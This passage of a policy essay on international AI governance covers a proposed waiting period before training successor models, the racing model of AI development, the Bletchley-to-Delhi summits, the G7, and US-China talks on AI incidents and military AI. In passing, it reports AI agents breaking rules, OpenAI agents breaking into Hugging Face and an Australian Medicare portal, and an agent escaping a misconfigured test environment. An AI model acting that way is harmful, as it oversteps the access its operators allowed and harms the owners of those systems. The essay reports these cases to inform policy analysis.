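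That waiting period would be less disruptive than a delay of the same length before release. A developer could presumably sell the new model during those weeks, so hospitals and software companies would not have to wait for it. The waiting period would immediately slow AI research, but it would allow time to find out whether the model is trustworthy before it is used to build its successor. The proposal fits the evidence fairly well. The catastrophe it is meant to prevent is speculative, but agents that break rules and AI that speeds up research have both been documented. The power to block training could be much more disruptive, depending on how often officials used it.

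David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that regulated companies shape to serve themselves. His suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic has the money and staff for audits that a smaller rival might struggle to afford, and it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A company that is already ahead can also gain from a slowdown.

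But the rules that Amodei describes would apply to Anthropic from the start, and the waiting period would reduce the advantage of having the strongest model. Capture would be much more plausible if the same duties applied to start-ups. Congress could test the charge by setting a high threshold and letting the government, instead of the companies, choose evaluators. Sacks comes from venture capital, which generally gains from light regulation, so a search for interests would have to include the plan's critics. Such interests are a reason to check both men's arguments, which can both be checked.

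### Evidence and interests

| Question | European Union | China | United Kingdom | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harms under binding rules | Sexual deepfakes; from December 2027, bias and error in high-risk uses | Forbidden content, fraud and unlabelled AI media | Sexual deepfakes and illegal content online | Sexual deepfakes |
| Weapons and loss of control | Binding duties for developers | Voluntary framework | Voluntary tests | Voluntary tests and commitments |
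| Strongest AI-specific sanction against a developer | Removal from the market, or a fine of 3% of turnover | Suspension of the service | None | None |
| Main official reason | Health, safety and rights in a single market | National security and social order, alongside development | Growth and national security | Competition with China and national security |

Evidence of harm is not enough to secure a rule. All four governments have binding rules against sexual deepfakes, where the evidence is easy to understand, the victims are identifiable, and few companies want to defend the product. Bias in hiring or lending is also documented, but applicants rarely know that software caused their rejection, and many businesses would have to pay for a remedy. The EU has postponed its rules on this bias, while Britain and the United States have given it less attention.

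Governments have mostly responded to laboratory tests of AI models with more testing. Britain and the United States responded to evidence about weapons and hacking by evaluating models with the companies' cooperation. Only the EU imposed general duties to address these dangers, and it did so in 2024, before much of the strongest evidence existed. It could act partly because no European company stood to lose as much as the American developers.

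The cause of the Accord is less clear. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the White House obtained the companies' commitments two months later. But in between, the leading chief executives had asked for a slowdown, and an election was approaching. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The companies' support probably made the Accord easier to sign but limited its contents, since voluntary commitments can include only what companies accept.

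Governments had much the same public evidence about OpenAI's agents in the autumn of 2026. The incidents put AI agents on every government's agenda, but each response depended mostly on what the government stood to lose and which legal powers it already had. Australia, whose Medicare portal an agent had entered, began preparing legislation. The European Commission used a law already in force to ask questions. The American government, which wants its companies to stay ahead of China, obtained promises. Britain, which fears losing access to American models, refused to make testing compulsory.

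## What governments have agreed with one another

Jonathan Reynolds argued that Britain might lose access to advanced models if it alone made testing compulsory. Larger countries have a similar problem. A state that restrains its own developers bears the whole cost in delayed products and lost business, but its citizens' safety also depends on developers abroad. An international agreement could solve this by committing other countries to the same restraint. Governments have signed many texts about AI since 2023, but very few of them restrain anyone.

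### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes the problem mathematically. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The more careful the winner was, the lower the chance of a disaster. A team gains most if it wins safely, less if a rival wins safely, and nothing if there is a disaster. The paper uses the term "enmity" for how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own.

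In an invented example with two countries, complete safety reduces a country's speed by 100 points and rules out a disaster, while 40% safety reduces it by 40 points and leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Country A starts 20 points ahead of country B, and both know it. Each values a safe win by the other half as much as its own.

If A chose complete safety, B would overtake it with 79% safety, because a 79% chance of the full prize is better than a guaranteed half. A therefore has to cut its own safety, and B can respond by cutting further, until A is at 40% and B is at 20%. B could still win by going slightly lower, but a 20% chance of the full prize is worth no more to B than a 40% chance of half of it. A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Both countries would have been better off if A had been completely safe, but they can't reach that outcome without an agreement that B trusts both itself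 and A to keep.

In the two-country model, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the countries (here 20% divided by 0.5, or 40%). Country A could have been completely safe if its lead had been 50 points, or if enmity had been 0.2, meaning that each country valued the other's safe win at 80% of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can raise the danger, and so can better information about who is ahead. If two countries each start with a capability anywhere from 0 to 50 points, the winner's safety averages about 33% when both can see both figures, but both choose 50% when neither knows even its own. A country that sees a rival just behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas for a country that knows neither figure, the same cut only slightly improves its chance of winning. Governments may therefore do better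 to exchange information about AI accidents and safety methods than about how capable their best models are.

### Objections to the racing model

Countries share an interest in safety, because an AI system that escapes control may first harm the country that built it. But a shared fear of disaster is not enough to prevent a race. In the model's example, both countries lose everything in a disaster, and they race anyway. It helps more if each government can also tolerate the other's success, which diplomacy can influence.

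The American lead over China may also be large enough to leave room for caution. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates in UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The American lead in models was recently about nine months, so one 90-day wait of the kind Dario Amodei proposes would use up about a third of it. American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. If competing with each other makes them cut corners, Congress could slow all of them equally without a treaty, as long as the lead over China lasted.

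The third objection is that the rivals may want different things. In the model, they compete for a single prize that only one can win. American officials often talk in those terms, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AI that surpasses human experts. China's government also wants strong models, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely the economy should use AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A country that sells useful AI to many customers can do well without finishing first. Having different goals makes restraint easier in principle, but a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too.

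### Four summits

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the *Bletchley Declaration*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They also listed bias, privacy and other present problems, and asked for proportionate regulation that favoured innovation. Their main promise was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

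At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal standing. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described severe risks in more detail than the Bletchley text had. They were concerned about models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, and they promised to work on thresholds at which such risks become severe. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies separately promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

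Governments had planned to return to thresholds at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Paris statement contains none. Its roughly 60 signatories, including China and India, focused on access to AI, jobs, the environment and market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States objected partly because it disliked international rules, and its vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text said too little about national security, which is one of the main reasons for having such rules.

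The *New Delhi Declaration* of February 2026 won the most support, with endorsements from more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China. It is mostly about economic growth, skills and wider access to AI, and relies on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but it could endorse the declaration because the text didn't create any.

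| Summit | Severe risks | Present harms | Growth and access | Main absent signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Main subject | Listed | Secondary | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Weapons and loss of oversight, with thresholds to follow | Secondary | Equal to safety | China (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, 2025 | Very little | Jobs, environment, concentrated markets | Main subject | United States, Britain |
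| Delhi, 2026 | Very little | Secondary | Main subject | None |

Sources: the summit declarations and statements

Over the same period, the evidence for severe risks grew stronger, as companies reported that their models might help with weapons, and criminals began using AI to hack. Yet the summit texts said less about these risks. This doesn't prove that governments had stopped worrying, because the hosts set the agenda and the later summits included many more countries. Britain invited a small group to discuss safety, while India wanted a summit about development.

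### The G7's turn to prosperity

Changing hosts and guests are less of a problem for the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose membership stayed the same. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) compares the group's texts over several years. In a voluntary code of conduct agreed in 2023, the G7 asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. A year later, its ministers still discussed risks and benefits together. But in June 2025 its leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety". They promised to speed up adoption, help small businesses and meet AI's demand for energy. Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the danger that some people would miss out.

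Kraus offers several explanations. The new American administration opposed foreign regulation of its technology companies and distrusted multilateral agreements, so other leaders may have avoided the subject to avoid conflict. Rivalry with China had also intensified, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Technology companies had lobbied against strict rules. AI was also succeeding commercially, and OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue.

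Donald Trump's election cannot be the whole explanation, because French policy had already changed. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral. Cédric O, a former minister and Mistral co-founder, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

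The timing of the G7's change suggests that American politics mattered more than company lobbying or rivalry with China. Companies were already lobbying in 2024, and the rivalry was already strong, yet the group still wrote about risks that year. Since the G7 works by consensus, one determined government can get a topic removed. Most likely, the change of US administration made the 2025 text so one-sided, and the other six governments put up little resistance because they hoped for commercial gains. However, DeepSeek's release also came in 2025, so the dates can't fully separate the effect of American politics from that of fear of China.

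Communiqués also leave out some of what governments do. Kraus notes that several national AI institutes were still testing models together in 2025, and that Britain and China had held their first dialogue on AI.

### Two scientific assessments

The most durable product of Bletchley is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments there commissioned. Its first full edition, in January 2025, covered a wide range of risks from general-purpose AI. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and left out bias, privacy and copyright.

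The narrower scope lets the experts examine hacking, weapons and loss of control in more depth, but a minister could easily mistake the table of contents for a list of priorities and neglect bias. Bias was left out as part of a division of labour, and it has a longer record of harm than most of the risks that remain.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider range of subjects. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Their preliminary report has seven parts, whose subjects include security, health and education, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, with shorter briefs on particular topics as AI changes. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses, so neither assessment gives governments a full account of AI in war.

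A broad panel covers each subject in less depth, but some governments can more easily accept it as representative. Bengio leads both bodies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

Governments have also disagreed over shared science. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. TIME reported the same month that the United States had withheld its support from Bengio's 2026 report. American officials objected to the UN's role in AI, and that objection applies even if a scientific panel restricts nothing. A government may dispute the panel's authority early because it expects later rules to rely on the panel's findings.

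### What lower-income countries asked for in Geneva

The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinated the preparations, reports in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that participants discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights. They exchanged views and produced a clearer list of needs, but the meeting set no limits on developers and created no new duties for states.

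Many speakers from lower-income countries spoke first about access. Nearly a quarter of humanity still doesn't use the internet, and countries gain less from the leading models when those models handle their languages badly. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations, told the meeting that people want better jobs, health and schools more than better AI. Participants asked for long-term investment in education, research and local companies, so that countries can adapt and govern AI as well as import it.

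They also asked for help with model evaluation, standards for government purchasing, and incident reporting. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of capacity for oversight one of the least-discussed divides. These requests complicate the usual picture in which rich countries care about safety and poor ones about growth. A health ministry that can't test a diagnostic tool may buy one that fails on its patients or refuse one that would have saved them. Testing staff could help it avoid both mistakes.

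Which countries are included also affects the evidence, because harms go uncounted where nobody studies them. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer, pointed out that even well-meaning discussions of AI governance take place disproportionately in Geneva. A fund for testing and incident reporting in lower-income countries would give those countries something they want and everyone else better data.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

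The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them could matter more than a text with 80 signatures. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva when Joe Biden was president, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That self-interest may make the dialogue last longer than goodwill alone would.

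At the leaders' next summit, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House stated that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence".

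Neither the United States nor China accepted a limit on development. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow down. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

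Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue also met that month. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting does not mention a session (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

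Bessent then announced a further agreement, on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he told CNBC both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second wording is narrower and would let a drone choose its own target in a small engagement. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so for now the evidence for one is a single American official's description of a conversation. According to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

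### What the incident channel still lacks

The United States and China have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they should report or what the recipient should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

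If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's server during a test, much as OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect American intelligence. A message from Washington within hours could prevent retaliation, but Washington could send one only if the company had noticed and reported the breach. OpenAI took about twelve weeks to do that in the Australian case.

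The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, which in the United States are mostly narrow or voluntary. Requiring prompt reports would make the American end of the channel much more useful. China might also doubt a late warning, because a government that had attacked would have the same reason to call the attack an accident.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two countries might begin by exchanging limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. This fits the racing model, in which knowing a rival's capabilities can increase risk-taking. A report that an agent escaped through a misconfigured test environment would help the other country secure its own tests while revealing little about how to build a better model.

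### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments began discussing them through a UN arms convention in 2013, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, as *The Science Diplomat* reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

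The delay in agreeing rules on autonomous weapons is probably due more to the negotiating process than to weak evidence. Armies have used drones with growing autonomy, and in 2021 UN investigators suggested that one such weapon may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, although they did not establish that it had acted by itself. Most governments have supported new rules in votes at the UN. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing these rules, works by consensus, so a few states with advanced weapons programmes can delay an agreement.

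States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Supporters would face the same choice between a weak text that includes the main military powers and a stronger one that leaves them out.

### Why limits are harder to agree on

These cases suggest that states agree more readily on shared science and warnings than on limits. Two international assessments came out less than three years after Bletchley, and the incident channel followed four months after Trump and Xi agreed to talk. The autonomous weapons talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. Negotiators also have a practical reason to start with easier issues. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought the United States and China would pursue farm trade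 before AI and chips because quick results build trust.

The pattern has exceptions. The United States voted against the UN panel and refused to sign the Paris statement, although neither would have limited its developers. Some limits have been easy to agree on. Biden and Xi could promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither wanted to hand it to a machine. The 27 EU countries accepted binding rules for advanced models, which was easier because they share a legislature and have few frontier developers to restrain. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign, though Kraus notes that it had sought exemptions for private companies.

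How much an agreement would disadvantage a government against a rival explains more of these cases than whether the text contains a limit. Governments accept limits on things they don't plan to do or that mainly affect someone else's companies. They also impose limits on each other. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese development by tightening access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. At the time, the United States was declining to limit its own development.

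This explanation rests on a small number of cases, most of which involve the American government. The American position changed sharply between Biden and Trump, so some of what looks like a general rule about states may only describe one administration. The cases also leave out negotiations that failed in private, because those produced no text to count.

Early agreements on communication can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. They could detect each other's tests in the atmosphere from a distance, so neither had to rely on the other's word. A limit on training AI models would be harder to check. Data centres are large and visible, but satellite pictures give only a rough idea of their computing power. The upper end of Cottier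 and Bye's estimate for a Huawei site was almost four times the lower end, so a country could double the computing power there without an inspector noticing.
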